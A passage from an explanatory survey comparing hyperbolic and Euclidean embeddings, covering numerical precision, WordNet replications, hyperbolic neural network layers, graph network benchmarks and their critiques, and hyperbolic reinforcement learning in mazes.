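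Distances calculated from z can still fail if the program uses the Lorentz formula. Two projects from 2026, by Klein and colleagues and by Bdeir and Landwehr, avoid the subtraction altogether. For points at radii a and b in directions u and v (vectors of length 1), and c = 1, they use

sinh²(d/2) = sinh²((a − b)/2) + ¼ sinh a sinh b ‖u − v‖².

The first term depends on the difference in radius and the second on the difference in direction. Neither can be negative, so no large numbers cancel. Bdeir and Landwehr derive a similar formula for weighted averages, which hyperbolic transformers use to combine information from several tokens. With this formula, the 32-bit limit rises from 8.3 to 17.3 and the bfloat16 limit from 2.8 to 6.2, both the same as the ball's.

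In 32-bit tests by Klein and colleagues, the older library geoopt returned NaN for distances at a radius of about 9. Their own formula still worked at a radius of 16, though with a typical error of 10 percent. They acknowledge that the formula only delays the failure, and they have not tested whether it improves trained models.

### Tilings and multi-part numbers

Placing points beyond that radius requires more digits. De Sa and colleagues used numbers with thousands of bits, implemented in software, but these are slow, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that train most neural networks do not support them.

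*Numerically Accurate Hyperbolic Embeddings Using Tiling-Based Models* (Yu and De Sa, 2019) proposed storing most of the digits as whole numbers. In the flat plane, one could use two whole numbers to record which unit square a point is in, and then record its position inside that square. Yu and De Sa do the same with identical four-sided tiles that cover the hyperbolic plane. A 3 × 3 matrix of whole numbers describes the motion that carries the central tile to the point's tile, and two ordinary numbers give the point's position within it.

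Whole-number arithmetic is exact, so the error stays tiny at any distance from the centre. In ordinary 64-bit Lorentz coordinates, a point at radius 30 can be stored about 23 units from its true position. The whole numbers get longer as the radius grows, as expected from the volume argument, but the method still compressed a Poincaré embedding of WordNet's nouns to 2 percent of its size.

Tilings are awkward to use in neural networks, however. Regular tilings of this kind do not exist in six or more dimensions, so Yu and De Sa combine several hyperbolic planes instead. They note in their next paper that GPUs also do not support multiplying matrices of very large integers.

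In *Representing Hyperbolic Space Accurately using Multi-Component Floats* (2021), Yu and De Sa write each coordinate as a sum of ordinary numbers stored separately. For example, 1 − 10⁻³⁰ becomes the pair 1 and −10⁻³⁰. To add two numbers, the program computes their rounded sum, uses a few subtractions to recover the exact rounding error, and stores that error as a second part. These are standard operations, so they run on GPUs, with what Yu and De Sa describe as a mild slowdown. *MCTensor* (2022) implements the approach in PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit, and tests it on WordNet's 1,181 mammal concepts.

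Van Spengler and Mettes used multi-part numbers in Sarkar's construction. Each additional 64-bit part adds 52 bits of precision, enough for another 36 units of radius. They got decent results for the moss tree with two parts per coordinate, but their most accurate embedding needs eight, which take eight times the memory of a single 64-bit number.

### The range that remains

Many tasks do not need such large radii. Nickel and Kiela's WordNet embeddings ranked ancestors well within the usual cap of 12.2.

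The usable range is narrower for neural networks because they usually run in 32 or 16 bits. Some trained vision-language models keep their points within one unit of the centre. All the formats in the table work there, but circles are at most 18 percent longer than flat circles of the same radius. At radius 8.3, circles are about 240 times as long as flat ones, but a standard 32-bit Lorentz model can no longer measure the distance between neighbouring points. In bfloat16, the model reaches this limit at radius 2.8, where circles are only three times as long as flat ones.

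## Does ordinary space with enough dimensions do just as well?

In Nickel and Kiela's 2017 results, Euclidean embeddings of WordNet scored far worse than the limited room in Euclidean space can explain. A replication found a likely cause, and with that cause removed, the Euclidean score in 200 dimensions was more than five times as high.

### Repeating the WordNet experiment

Bansal and Benton reran the reconstruction test using Nickel and Kiela's released code. They tuned the learning rate separately for each geometry, from 0.01 to 1,000, and trained each embedding for 1,500 passes. They also set no limit on how far points in flat space could move from the origin. The first three columns of scores give mean average precision (MAP), and the last two give mean rank.

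| Dimensions | Flat, 2017 | Flat, 2021 | Poincaré, 2021 | Rank, flat, 2021 | Rank, Poincaré, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.856 | 3,646 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.887 | 1,455 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 0.087 | 0.112 | 0.891 | 244 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 0.140 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.162 | 0.917 | 0.892 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.168 | 0.922 | 0.893 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

In 50 dimensions, flat space ties with hyperbolic space on MAP and has a better mean rank. At 100 dimensions and above, it beats hyperbolic space on both measures, including the Lorentz version. In 20 dimensions or fewer, it still fails badly.

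Nickel and Kiela told Bansal and Benton that they had originally regularised the flat embeddings, and that the embeddings did better without it. Bansal and Benton suspect that the regularisation kept the flat points inside a ball of radius 1, a limit that Poincaré embeddings need but flat ones do not. When they imposed that limit in 100 dimensions, MAP fell from 0.917 to about 0.12, close to the 2017 figure. With a radius of 2, MAP was 0.383, and a radius of 5 did not lower it.

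Such a limit is probably so damaging because the training loss becomes small only when the negatives are several units further away than the ancestor. Two points in flat space at norm 1 in perpendicular directions have a squared distance of 2. Even if bird is at the same point as owl and all ten negatives are at that distance, the loss is still 0.86. At norm 5, the squared distance is 50 and the loss is almost zero. The Poincaré ball also has radius 1, but distances inside it have no upper limit.

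Bansal and Benton did not repeat the link-prediction test because Nickel and Kiela had not released the code or the held-out pairs. Their result therefore shows that flat space can represent WordNet's hierarchy, but it does not show how well flat embeddings predict missing links.

### A perpendicular axis for every edge

Flat space can even reproduce the distances in a tree exactly, if the square of the flat distance represents the tree distance. To explain why some probes of sentence structure predict squared distances, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) give a short construction in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. It puts the root at the origin and places every other node one unit from its parent, along an axis that no other edge uses.

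One example is a tree with animal at the root, bird and mammal below it, and owl and robin below bird. It has four edges, so it needs four axes.

| Node | Edge to bird | Edge to mammal | Edge to owl | Edge to robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mammal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Owl | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Robin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting mammal from owl gives (1, −1, 1, 0), whose squared length is 3, and the path between them, through bird and animal, has three edges. Subtracting robin from owl gives (0, 0, 1, −1), whose squared length is 2, and the path between them has two edges. This works for any two nodes because the edges they share on the way up to the root cancel. Each of the m edges on the path between them leaves a single 1 or −1, so by Pythagoras the squared length is m.

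*Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (Layer and Rhodes, 2016) extends the construction to edges of any length w by taking a step of length √w for each edge. Biologists had already noticed that the square roots of distances on an evolutionary tree fit into flat space, but their proof had a gap. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) uses the same idea to measure distances between the leaves of decision trees.

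This doesn't contradict Bourgain's bound, which applies to unsquared distance. Without squaring, the ends of a path of m edges are √m apart. If the longest path in a tree has 36 edges, the distortion is 6, more than twice that of Bourgain's own embedding of a tree as deep as WordNet. To preserve unsquared distance exactly, the path from owl to robin would have to go straight through bird. Instead it turns a right angle there, which makes the straight-line distance shorter than the path, and squaring corrects the difference.

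Coenen and colleagues prove that raising Euclidean distances to a power below 2 cannot reproduce the distances in every tree, because for any such power some star has too many leaves. For a star with three leaves, each one unit from the center, the power 1.26 is enough. The leaves can be placed √3 apart, and √3 to that power is 2, their distance in the tree. With 100 leaves, the power has to be at least 1.97.

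Squaring does not change the order of distances, so the embedding is exact for any task that needs only ranks. If each edge of length w becomes a step of length √w, the embedding can also reproduce De Sa and colleagues' tree with doubling edge lengths. It then ranks every concept's ancestors first, as the WordNet test requires.

Points between the nodes are less useful because they don't follow the tree. The midpoint of owl and robin, (1, 0, ½, ½), is at a squared distance of ½ from each, while bird is at a distance of 1 from each in the tree. In hyperbolic space with long edges, the geodesic from owl to robin passes close to bird, so averages and intermediate points do follow the tree.

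The exact version also needs many dimensions. Layer and Rhodes prove that any n nodes of a tree span exactly n − 1 dimensions under this embedding, so they can't be arranged in fewer. A tree the size of WordNet needs 82,114 dimensions.

### Fewer axes, with small errors

Coenen and colleagues use fewer dimensions by giving each edge a random direction instead of its own axis. Random directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. For a path of m edges in d dimensions, the squared distance is m on average, with a typical error of m√(2/d). The formula printed in their paper contains an error. The typical error is 20 percent of the squared distance in 50 dimensions, 8 percent in 300 and 5 percent in 768, the width of the base version of BERT. WordNet has over three billion pairs of nouns, and the largest errors among them would be several times the typical error.

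*Hierarchical Retrieval* (You, Jayaram and colleagues at Google, 2025) uses random directions to find ancestors directly. Each concept gets two vectors in ordinary space, one to use as a query and one to use as a possible answer, and the dot product scores each pair. With two vectors per concept, a search for owl can return bird without a search for bird returning owl. In the paper's construction, the answer vectors are random, and each query vector is the sum of the answer vectors for the concept and its ancestors, scaled to length 1. The query then has a clearly positive dot product with each vector in the sum and a dot product near zero with the rest. If there are n concepts and none has more than s correct answers, on the order of s log n dimensions are enough.

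On small artificial trees, trained vectors needed far fewer dimensions than the construction. On WordNet's nouns, counting only ancestors up to eight steps away, ordinary training in 64 dimensions found 94 percent of parents but only 19 percent of the most distant ancestors. You et al. then added a second round of training that favoured distant pairs, which raised the share of the most distant ancestors found to 76 percent. Overall recall rose from 43.0 to 60.1 percent in 16 dimensions, from 61.8 to 87.3 percent in 32, and from 71.4 to 92.3 percent in 64.

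They also trained a hyperbolic version in 16 dimensions, without the second round. It reached 45.4 percent, compared with 43.0 percent for flat space under the same training. Changing the geometry gained 2.4 points, while changing the training gained 17. The second round might have improved the hyperbolic version too, but You and colleagues did not report trying it.

### One radius for every image

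Moreira, Costeira and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperbolic vs Euclidean Embeddings in Few-Shot Learning*, prove that the volume of a hyperbolic ball concentrates near its boundary as the number of dimensions grows, as it does in a flat ball. With curvature −1, half the volume of a large ball lies within 0.69 of the boundary in two dimensions, and within 0.0055 in 128. Nearly all random points in the 128-dimensional ball have almost the same radius, so radius cannot separate general concepts from specific ones.

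Training does not place points at random, but a common loss for image classifiers also pushes them outwards. The loss is lower when each image is closer to the centre of its own class than to the centres of other classes. Once the classes point in different directions, moving everything outwards increases the distances between them and keeps lowering the loss, so the loss has no minimum at any finite radius. Moreira and colleagues state that it has no lower limit, but it cannot go below zero because it is minus the logarithm of a probability.

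They trained image classifiers in 128 to 1,024 dimensions and measured the radii of the embeddings. In one test on bird photographs, every image's embedding had a norm of 9.99 in a ball of radius 10, a dimensionless radius of about 7.6. At that radius, curvature would strongly affect the distances between points if their radii differed. Because the radii were all the same, the distance between two points depended only on the angle between them, so the points could just as well lie on a sphere in flat space.

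Moreira and colleagues compared hyperbolic classifiers with a flat classifier that rescales every vector to the same length. The task was to sort images into five unfamiliar classes after seeing one or five examples of each. They used two image collections and four numbers of dimensions, which gave 16 comparisons. The fixed-length flat classifier beat the best hyperbolic one in 12 and was at most 0.3 percentage points behind in the other four. With one example per class and 1,024 dimensions, accuracy on the bird images was 67.9 percent for the fixed-length classifier and 67.2 percent for the hyperbolic one. The usual flat baseline, with free lengths and squared distances, reached only 55.6 percent. Earlier papers had compared hyperbolic classifiers with that baseline and so overstated the benefit of curvature.

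The images did not always gather at the boundary. In 128 dimensions, one model's embeddings of the more varied image collection had norms from 3.8 to 7.4 in a ball of radius 14.1. Moreira and colleagues also suggest that a single radius may be right for photographs, because each photograph of a bird shows a particular bird, which makes every image a leaf of the hierarchy. So their result applies less clearly to a taxonomy like WordNet, where general concepts have their own points.

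### Crowding and generalisation

A more recent theoretical case for hyperbolic space comes from Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Euclidean Crowding-Driven Adaptive Euclidean-Hyperbolic Graph Learning*. They apply the volume argument to a tree one level at a time. If a level has N nodes, all within distance A of the root in d flat dimensions, then some two of them are at most

4A · N^(−1/d)

apart. Since N grows exponentially with depth, a flat embedding in few dimensions must either squeeze the nodes of a deep level together or stretch the edges to make room.

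Take a tree with three children per node and edges of length 1. Level 10 has 59,049 nodes. In two dimensions, the bound forces at least two of them to within 0.16 of each other, but in five dimensions it allows a gap of 4.4. Siblings are 2 apart in the tree, so the bound no longer rules out keeping them that far apart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that extra dimensions ease the crowding.

They then connect crowding with generalisation, or how well a model does on data it was not trained on. Their model predicts a link between two nodes when they are close together. Let Δ be the smallest distance between unlinked nodes minus the largest distance between linked ones. A standard upper bound on the error for new data contains a term proportional to 1/Δ, so the bound gets looser as crowding shrinks Δ.

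A looser bound does not mean the error is larger. The theorem also assumes that Δ is larger in hyperbolic space and that the two kinds of model are equally flexible. In flat space with enough dimensions, Δ need not shrink as the tree gets deeper, because the embedding with one axis per edge always keeps linked nodes exactly 1 apart and unlinked nodes at least √2 apart.

Chen and colleagues still found a benefit that lack of room does not explain. They added one exponential map to the end of an ordinary graph neural network and measured its link predictions by AUC. This is the chance that a true link gets a higher score than a false one. The AUC rose from 87.1 to 94.9 percent on a disease-spread network that is exactly a tree, and from 95.1 to 97.2 percent on a nearly tree-like network of airports. It fell on two less tree-like citation networks, from 93.8 to 92.4 percent and from 95.8 to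 92.0 percent.

The flat network did not exceed 87.1 percent on the disease data at any size from 8 to 64 dimensions. Since 64 flat dimensions have ample room for a graph of this kind, the hyperbolic distance probably made a good layout easier to learn. There may be a good flat layout that ordinary training does not find.

### Paintings and their styles

Flo and Grossmann (2026), in *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks*, compared hyperbolic and ordinary space on 81,446 paintings in 27 styles. They arranged the styles in a tree based on art history, where Baroque leads to Rococo, for example. A small network takes image features from CLIP, a vision-language model they left unchanged, and places each painting near a learned point, or prototype, for its style. A penalty pulls the distances between prototypes towards the distances in the tree. The two versions differ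 only in the space that holds the prototypes and paintings.

The best flat version identified the style of 65.9 percent of paintings, and the best hyperbolic version 60.6 percent. A simple linear classifier on the same CLIP features reached 64.1 percent, so neither geometry helped much in identifying style.

Hyperbolic space did better on sibling recall, which measures how well a painting's five nearest neighbours cover the styles next to its own in the tree. In eight dimensions, sibling recall was 0.195 for hyperbolic space, 0.149 for flat space and 0.160 for the CLIP features alone. Hyperbolic space still led when Flo and Grossmann replaced their tree with ones computed from image features. Across all sizes they report an average lead of 8.7 percentage points, but that figure uses the best of four curvatures for each comparison, and flat space has no curvature to adjust.

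Hyperbolic space's advantage does not follow the pattern that crowding predicts. Crowding should hurt flat space most in two dimensions, where it has the least room, but its sibling recall there was 0.221, compared with about 0.19 for hyperbolic space. Flat space's recall then fell as dimensions were added, reaching 0.142 in 64 dimensions. The volume argument also stops applying at about five dimensions, because there are only 27 styles.

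Part of the hyperbolic version's lead in sibling recall may come from the same errors that lower its accuracy. Placing a painting among works of a neighbouring style can count as an error in classification but a success in sibling recall. Flo and Grossmann found that the hyperbolic version's mistakes fell more often on sibling styles, and that increasing the curvature raised sibling recall but lowered accuracy. A user who wants related paintings may well prefer this trade-off.

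Neither space was clearly better at representing the whole tree. Average distortion was slightly lower in flat space, and the rank correlation between prototype distances and tree distances showed no reliable difference. Even in two dimensions, the hyperbolic prototypes settled in a thin ring near the edge, with norms of about 0.56 in a ball of radius 0.58. Baroque and Rococo therefore had almost the same radius despite their different depths in the tree. Concentration of volume cannot be the main cause of the ring in two dimensions, so the training loss is the more likely cause.

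### Dimensions, depth and the task

Hyperbolic space has the clearest advantage when an embedding can use only a few numbers per item. For WordNet, flat space does just as well once it has somewhere between 20 and 50 dimensions. Giving each node a weight as well as a flat position can also reduce the number of dimensions needed. Bläsius and colleagues used this method to recover the links of a citation network almost perfectly in eight dimensions, with an F1 score of 0.9999. The best ordinary flat method they tested scored 0.64 in eight dimensions and 0.992 in 128.

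Distances in a tree are harder to preserve exactly in both geometries as the tree gets deeper. Bourgain's bound on Euclidean distortion hardly matters for a taxonomy like WordNet, but a deep, narrow tree can exceed the range of 64-bit hyperbolic coordinates even when it has few nodes.

Hyperbolic space keeps an advantage over flat space, however many dimensions are used, when a task needs unsquared tree distances. *Hyperbolic Distance Matrices* (2020) fitted random trees with edges of varying length in both spaces. The average relative error was smaller in hyperbolic space, even with no limit on the number of dimensions in the flat embedding. If the task allows squared distances, flat space can represent the tree distances exactly.

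For ranking tasks, such as finding a concept's ancestors, 50 to 100 flat dimensions are enough for WordNet. Flat vectors are also more practical in large retrieval systems, which rely on fast approximate search. You et al. point out that this kind of search lacks an efficient hyperbolic counterpart. For labeling tasks, the experiments on birds and paintings give little reason to use hyperbolic space instead.

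## How do neural network layers work in hyperbolic space, and when do they help?

A layer of an ordinary neural network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned vector called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate. Neither the multiplication nor the addition carries over directly to hyperbolic space. In the Poincaré ball, doubling the coordinates of a point at norm 0.9 moves it to norm 1.8, outside the ball. Even when adding a vector keeps points inside the ball, it can move them by different hyperbolic distances. An outward shift of 0.09 moves a point at the centre by 0.18, but a point at norm 0.9 by 2.35.

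Some networks do their arithmetic in the flat tangent space at the origin. Others multiply the Lorentz coordinates by a matrix and then correct the result so that it lies on the hyperboloid.

### Tangent-space layers and Möbius addition

Ganea and colleagues introduced the tangent-space method in 2018. To multiply a point x by a matrix M, they take the point to the tangent space, multiply there, and return:

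M ⊗ x = exp₀(M log₀(x)).

If M doubles every vector, it moves a point at norm 0.9 to norm 0.9945, which is twice as far from the centre in hyperbolic distance.

For the bias they use Möbius addition, which for c = 1 is

x ⊕ y = ((1 + 2x·y + ‖y‖²)x + (1 − ‖x‖²)y) / (1 + 2x·y + ‖x‖²‖y‖²).

For two points on the same line through the centre, this reduces to (x + y)/(1 + xy), the rule for adding speeds in special relativity. The result always stays inside the ball. For example, 0.6 ⊕ 0.6 is 0.88. If the points are not on the same line through the centre, the order matters. For example, (0.6, 0) ⊕ (0, 0.6) is 25 degrees from the first axis, while (0, 0.6) ⊕ (0.6, 0) is 65 degrees from it. Adding a bias b to any point moves it by the hyperbolic distance from the centre to b.

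### How the maps cancel

Leave out the bias for a moment, and write f₁ and f₂ for the ordinary matrix and nonlinearity of two consecutive layers. The two layers together compute

exp₀(f₂(log₀(exp₀(f₁(log₀(x)))))) = exp₀(f₂(f₁(log₀(x)))).

The logarithmic map in the middle undoes the exponential map before it. The same happens between every pair of layers, so a network of any depth reduces to one logarithmic map, an ordinary flat network and one exponential map. If an exponential map placed flat input vectors in the ball, the remaining logarithmic map cancels too. Ganea and colleagues point this out and conclude that only the bias additions between layers distinguish their network from a flat one.

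Adding a bias in the ball differs more from flat addition when the points are farther from the centre. Mapping two perpendicular tangent vectors of length 1 into the ball, adding them there and mapping the result back gives (1.61, 0.43), while flat addition gives (1, 1). With vectors of length 0.1, the results are (0.101, 0.099) and (0.1, 0.1). A tangent-space network whose points stay near the centre is therefore almost exactly a flat network. *sHGCN*, a simplified graph network from 2025, uses the ball only to add the bias. It combines neighbouring nodes and applies the nonlinearity in flat space.

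### Classifying with hyperbolic hyperplanes

Even if the layers are nearly flat, the last step of a network can use hyperbolic distance. An ordinary classifier gives each class a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, and scores an input by its signed distance from that boundary. Ganea and colleagues define a hyperbolic hyperplane as all the geodesics that pass through a point p at right angles to a direction a. The distance from x to it is

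arsinh( 2|z·a| / ((1 − ‖z‖²)‖a‖) ), where z = (−p) ⊕ x.

They tested this classifier on Nickel and Kiela's embeddings of WordNet, using it to predict whether a concept belonged to a given subtree. In three dimensions, it identified animals with an F1 score of 91.9, compared with 68.4 for a flat classifier on the same coordinates. In ten dimensions, both scored about 99. For the much smaller subtree of workers, the hyperbolic classifier still did better in ten dimensions, scoring 66.8 against 47.3. The embeddings were trained with hyperbolic distances, which favours a classifier that uses the same distances.

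Results were mixed when Ganea and colleagues trained whole networks to process sentences in five dimensions. One task was to recognise whether one word sequence was a corrupted copy of the beginning of another. With 10 percent of the words replaced, a simple hyperbolic network was right 96.9 percent of the time and its flat counterpart 89.6 percent. With half the words replaced, the hyperbolic network scored 62.9 percent and the flat one 72.1. Another task used real sentence pairs and was to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The best flat network scored 81.5 percent and the best hyperbolic one 81.2.

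### Layers that act on Lorentz coordinates

Chen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Fully Hyperbolic Neural Networks*, do without the tangent space. Their layer multiplies all the Lorentz coordinates of x, including time, by a matrix W. It uses the result as the new space coordinates and computes the time coordinate that puts the point back on the hyperboloid:

y = ( √(‖Wx‖² + 1/c), Wx ).

With c = 1, the point with time coordinate 1.25 and space coordinate 0.75 is 0.69 from the centre. If W doubles the space coordinate, the new point is (1.80, 1.50), at distance 1.19. A tangent-space layer would double the distance instead, to 1.39.

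A tangent-space matrix cannot move the centre, because the logarithmic map sends the centre to the zero vector. The Lorentz layer's matrix W can move it, because W also acts on the time coordinate, which is 1 at the centre. The Lorentz layer can therefore perform boosts, which shift the whole space along a direction without changing any distances. Chen and colleagues prove that tangent-space matrices include rotations but no boosts, and argue that this limits older networks. Their proof does not cover the Möbius bias in those networks, which also moves the centre.

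Chen and colleagues tested the layer on WN18RR, a set of WordNet concepts joined by 11 kinds of relation, by having models rank candidates for missing links. Their model, HyboNet, scored a mean reciprocal rank of 0.489 in 32 dimensions, while the best flat model they list scored 0.473 with 1,000 dimensions. On a set of general facts, the 32-dimensional HyboNet scored 0.334 and the best flat model 0.347. They kept the stored positions in these 32-dimensional models within 1.2 of the centre, where a circle is at most about 26 percent longer than a flat circle of the same radius.

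The layer needs large weights to place points far from the centre. When c = 1, the output's distance from the centre is arsinh ‖Wx‖, which at large radius grows only with the logarithm of the weights, so moving a distant point one unit further out requires weights about 2.7 times as large. The layers in *Fast and Geometrically Grounded Lorentz Neural Networks* (2026) and *Intrinsic Lorentz Neural Network* (2026) instead compute the input's signed hyperbolic distances from learned hyperplanes and build the output from those. This follows flat layers more closely, since each output of a flat layer is a scaled distance from a hyperplane.

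### Attention and weighted midpoints

Attention layers, the core of the transformers behind modern language models, let each token collect information from other tokens. Each token has three vectors, called its query, key and value. For each token, the layer compares the query with every key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values.

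*Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) adapted both steps. It compares queries and keys by hyperbolic distance, so that closer keys get more weight, and it averages the values with the Einstein midpoint, which is computed in the Klein model. A point's Klein coordinates are its Lorentz space coordinates divided by its time coordinate. The midpoint is the weighted average of the points' Klein coordinates, with each weight first multiplied by that point's time coordinate.

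Chen and colleagues average directly in Lorentz coordinates. They compute the weighted sum s = Σ wᵢxᵢ and rescale it to return to the hyperboloid:

μ = s / √(−c⟨s, s⟩).

They leave open how this centroid relates to the Einstein midpoint, but the two are the same point. Dividing the centroid's space coordinates by its time coordinate gives the Einstein midpoint formula. Another option is the Fréchet mean, which minimises the sum of squared hyperbolic distances but has no closed-form expression. In Chen and colleagues' tests it was 400 times slower and no more accurate.

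Hyperbolic averages behave somewhat like common ancestors. The midpoint of two points that lie 5 units from the centre in perpendicular directions is only 0.88 units from the centre, compared with 3.54 in flat space.

Chen and colleagues compared three transformers on English–German translation: a Euclidean one, one that used hyperbolic space only for attention (as in the 2018 paper), and HyboNet. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

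| Dimensions | Flat | Hyperbolic attention only | HyboNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 17.0 | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| 128 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 23.3 |
| 256 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 26.2 |
| 512 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 28.2 |

HyboNet's lead over the flat model shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.9 as the number of dimensions increases. The flat model's score in 512 dimensions comes from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the remaining gap. For translation, Chen and colleagues also used a looser version of their layer that sets each point's radius separately. They describe this version as "no longer fully hyperbolic". Several later language models use layers from this family.

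### A hyperbolic graph convolution

Graph neural networks learn from items joined by links, such as papers joined by citations. Each item, or node, starts with a vector of features, and each layer updates that vector using the vectors of the node's neighbours. *Hyperbolic Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chami, Ying and colleagues, 2019) introduced a hyperbolic version called HGCN.

1. Map each node's features onto the hyperboloid with the exponential map at the centre.
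2. Multiply by a weight matrix in the tangent space at the centre, map back, and add a bias.
3. For each node, compute a weight for every neighbour with a small flat network.
4. Map the neighbours into the tangent space at the node itself, take their weighted average there, and map it back.
5. Apply the nonlinearity in the tangent space at the centre, and map back to a hyperboloid whose curvature the network has learned.
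6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each further layer.

HGCN predicts links from the hyperbolic distance between the final points. It classifies nodes by mapping the points back to the tangent space and using an ordinary classifier there.

The exponential map at the end of step 5 cancels with the logarithmic map at the start of the next step 2, so only the bias, the averaging in step 4 and the final distance remain hyperbolic. Averaging at each node instead of at the centre raised link prediction AUC on one dataset from 80.9 to just 82.0 percent. Letting the network learn its curvature raised it further to 90.8 percent. Because changing the curvature is equivalent to rescaling the points, Chami and colleagues attribute this gain to rounding and to easier training when the vectors have a suitable scale.

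The next table compares HGCN with the best of four flat graph networks, all in 16 dimensions. Gromov's δ measures how far a graph departs from a tree and is 0 for a tree. Disease is a simulated epidemic that spreads along a tree, Airport is a network of flight routes, and PubMed and Cora are citation networks.

| Dataset | δ | Links, flat | Links, HGCN | Node classes, flat | Node classes, HGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
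| Disease | 0 | 69.8 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 74.5 |
| Airport | 1 | 90.5 | 96.4 | 82.1 | 90.6 |
| PubMed | 3.5 | 94.1 | 96.3 | 79.0 | 80.3 |
| Cora | 11 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 79.9 |

HGCN's lead in link prediction shrinks as the graphs become less tree-like, and on Cora HGCN falls behind. Chami and colleagues took this as evidence that hyperbolic geometry suits tree-like graphs. Later papers, including the HyboNet paper, reused their datasets.

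### Katsman and Gilbert's critique

In 2024, Katsman and Gilbert found that a two-line bug in the published code for these experiments forced a flat baseline's vectors into a ball of radius 1. They removed this limit and retuned the simplest baseline, a multilayer perceptron, which uses a node's features but ignores the graph. Bansal and Benton had suspected the same limit in the 2017 WordNet experiment. Disease-M is a variant of Disease made of several trees.

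| Task | Perceptron, original | Perceptron, fixed | HGCN | HyboNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, links | 72.6 | 98.7 | 90.8 | 96.8 |
| Disease-M, links | 55.3 | 99.1 | 78.1 | – |
| Airport, links | 89.8 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Disease, node classes | 28.8 | 80.3 | 74.5 | 96.0 |
| Airport, node classes | 68.6 | 95.9 | 90.6 | 90.9 |

The fixed perceptron matches or beats HGCN on every task without using any links. HyboNet still leads by a large margin only on Disease node classification. On Airport node classification, a hyperbolic network that Katsman and others published in 2023 scored 97.4, slightly above the perceptron. Katsman and Gilbert took the flat graph networks' scores from earlier papers, so their results don't show how well those networks would do with the bug removed and careful tuning.

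They conclude that most of these tasks cannot test the value of hyperbolic geometry, because the features alone nearly solve them. They also object to choosing datasets by δ, because δ describes the graph but not the features that the neural network receives. For example, large airports in New York and Shanghai can have similar features and still be far apart in the graph. δ is also 0 for every tree, regardless of how much the tree branches.

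The critique is weaker for knowledge graphs. On WN18RR in 32 dimensions, careful tuning raised the best flat model's mean reciprocal rank only from 0.463 to 0.466, while its hyperbolic counterpart scored 0.472. In another pair of models, the flat version scored higher even before tuning.

Katsman and Gilbert propose that researchers first try a well-tuned perceptron on a dataset and use that dataset to compare graph networks only if the perceptron fails. They also recommend giving networks explicit information about each node's position in the graph and developing measures that cover the graph and its features together.

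For testing, they generate trees in which they control how much the features reveal about the tree. The root gets 1,000 random numbers as features, and every other node gets γ times its parent's numbers plus fresh random ones. At γ = 0 the features contain no information about the tree, while from γ = 0.4 upward the perceptron solves link prediction without using the graph. On a tree of 1,111 nodes with ten children per parent and γ = 0, the perceptron's AUC was 54.4 percent and a basic flat graph network's was 55.5, both close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. HyboNet reached 68.4. This is evidence for the hyperbolic model from its critics' own test, although HyboNet differs from the basic network in more than its geometry, including its use of attention.

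### Finding a way through mazes

A more recent positive result comes from *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers with Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2026), in which robots in simulated mazes learn by trial and error to reach any goal they are given. One network turns the robot's situation and a possible action into a vector, and another turns the goal into a vector. Training pulls the two vectors together if the robot reached that goal later in the same run, and pushes them apart if the goal comes from a different run. The robot then learns to choose actions that bring the first vector close to the goal's vector.

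The hyperbolic version changes only the end of each network. It adds one exponential map and one Lorentz layer with a recomputed time coordinate after the ordinary layers, and it replaces Euclidean distance with hyperbolic distance. In a network with 16 ordinary layers, these changes increase the number of parameters by about 0.26 percent and slow training by 6 percent.

Klein and colleagues argue that flat distance misleads an agent in a maze, because a goal just behind a wall can be a long walk away. In a U-shaped maze, they compared goals at similar straight-line distances whose routes differed in length by at least ten units. The hyperbolic networks placed the goal with the longer route further away more often than the flat networks did, and the flat networks tended to steer the agent into the wall.

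Lack of room in flat space cannot explain this difference, because a U-shaped corridor has no branches and flat space could represent its walking distances almost exactly by straightening it out. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that flat networks can learn these distances too, but argue that they need more layers. Hyperbolic layers therefore probably help by making the distances easier to learn during training.

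With 16 layers each and ten training runs per method, the hyperbolic agents did better on most tasks, especially in mazes with a humanoid robot. They did worse when the humanoid had to cross an open arena, where the shortest route is a straight line. Varying the curvature gives the best evidence that geometry matters. In two mazes with a four-legged robot, lowering c from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced the hyperbolic agent's performance to that of the flat agent, even though the extra layer remained. In the open arena, the same change removed the hyperbolic agent's disadvantage. The hyperbolic agent also did better at pushing a ball across an open arena, which fits this account less well. Klein and colleagues suggest that the robot needs curved paths to get around the ball.

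The comparison in the paper's title comes from a U-shaped humanoid maze. A hyperbolic agent with 64 layers spent 240 steps of each 1,000-step episode at the goal, while a flat agent with up to 1,024 layers spent about 100. The hyperbolic agent had 12.9 million parameters to the flat agent's 169.9 million and trained about 12 times as fast. Klein and colleagues took the flat agent's score from a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues rather than running it again. They also trained their own flat agents with 64 layers, which rarely stayed at the goal.

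They then trained agents on fixed recordings, with no new trial and error. When they made only the network that judges distances to the goal hyperbolic, the average success rate rose on seven of eight tasks. The largest gain, from 43.7 to 80.2 percent, was in a maze where the agent had to combine short recorded routes into a long one. In a large humanoid maze, success fell slightly, from 23.5 to 20.5 percent.

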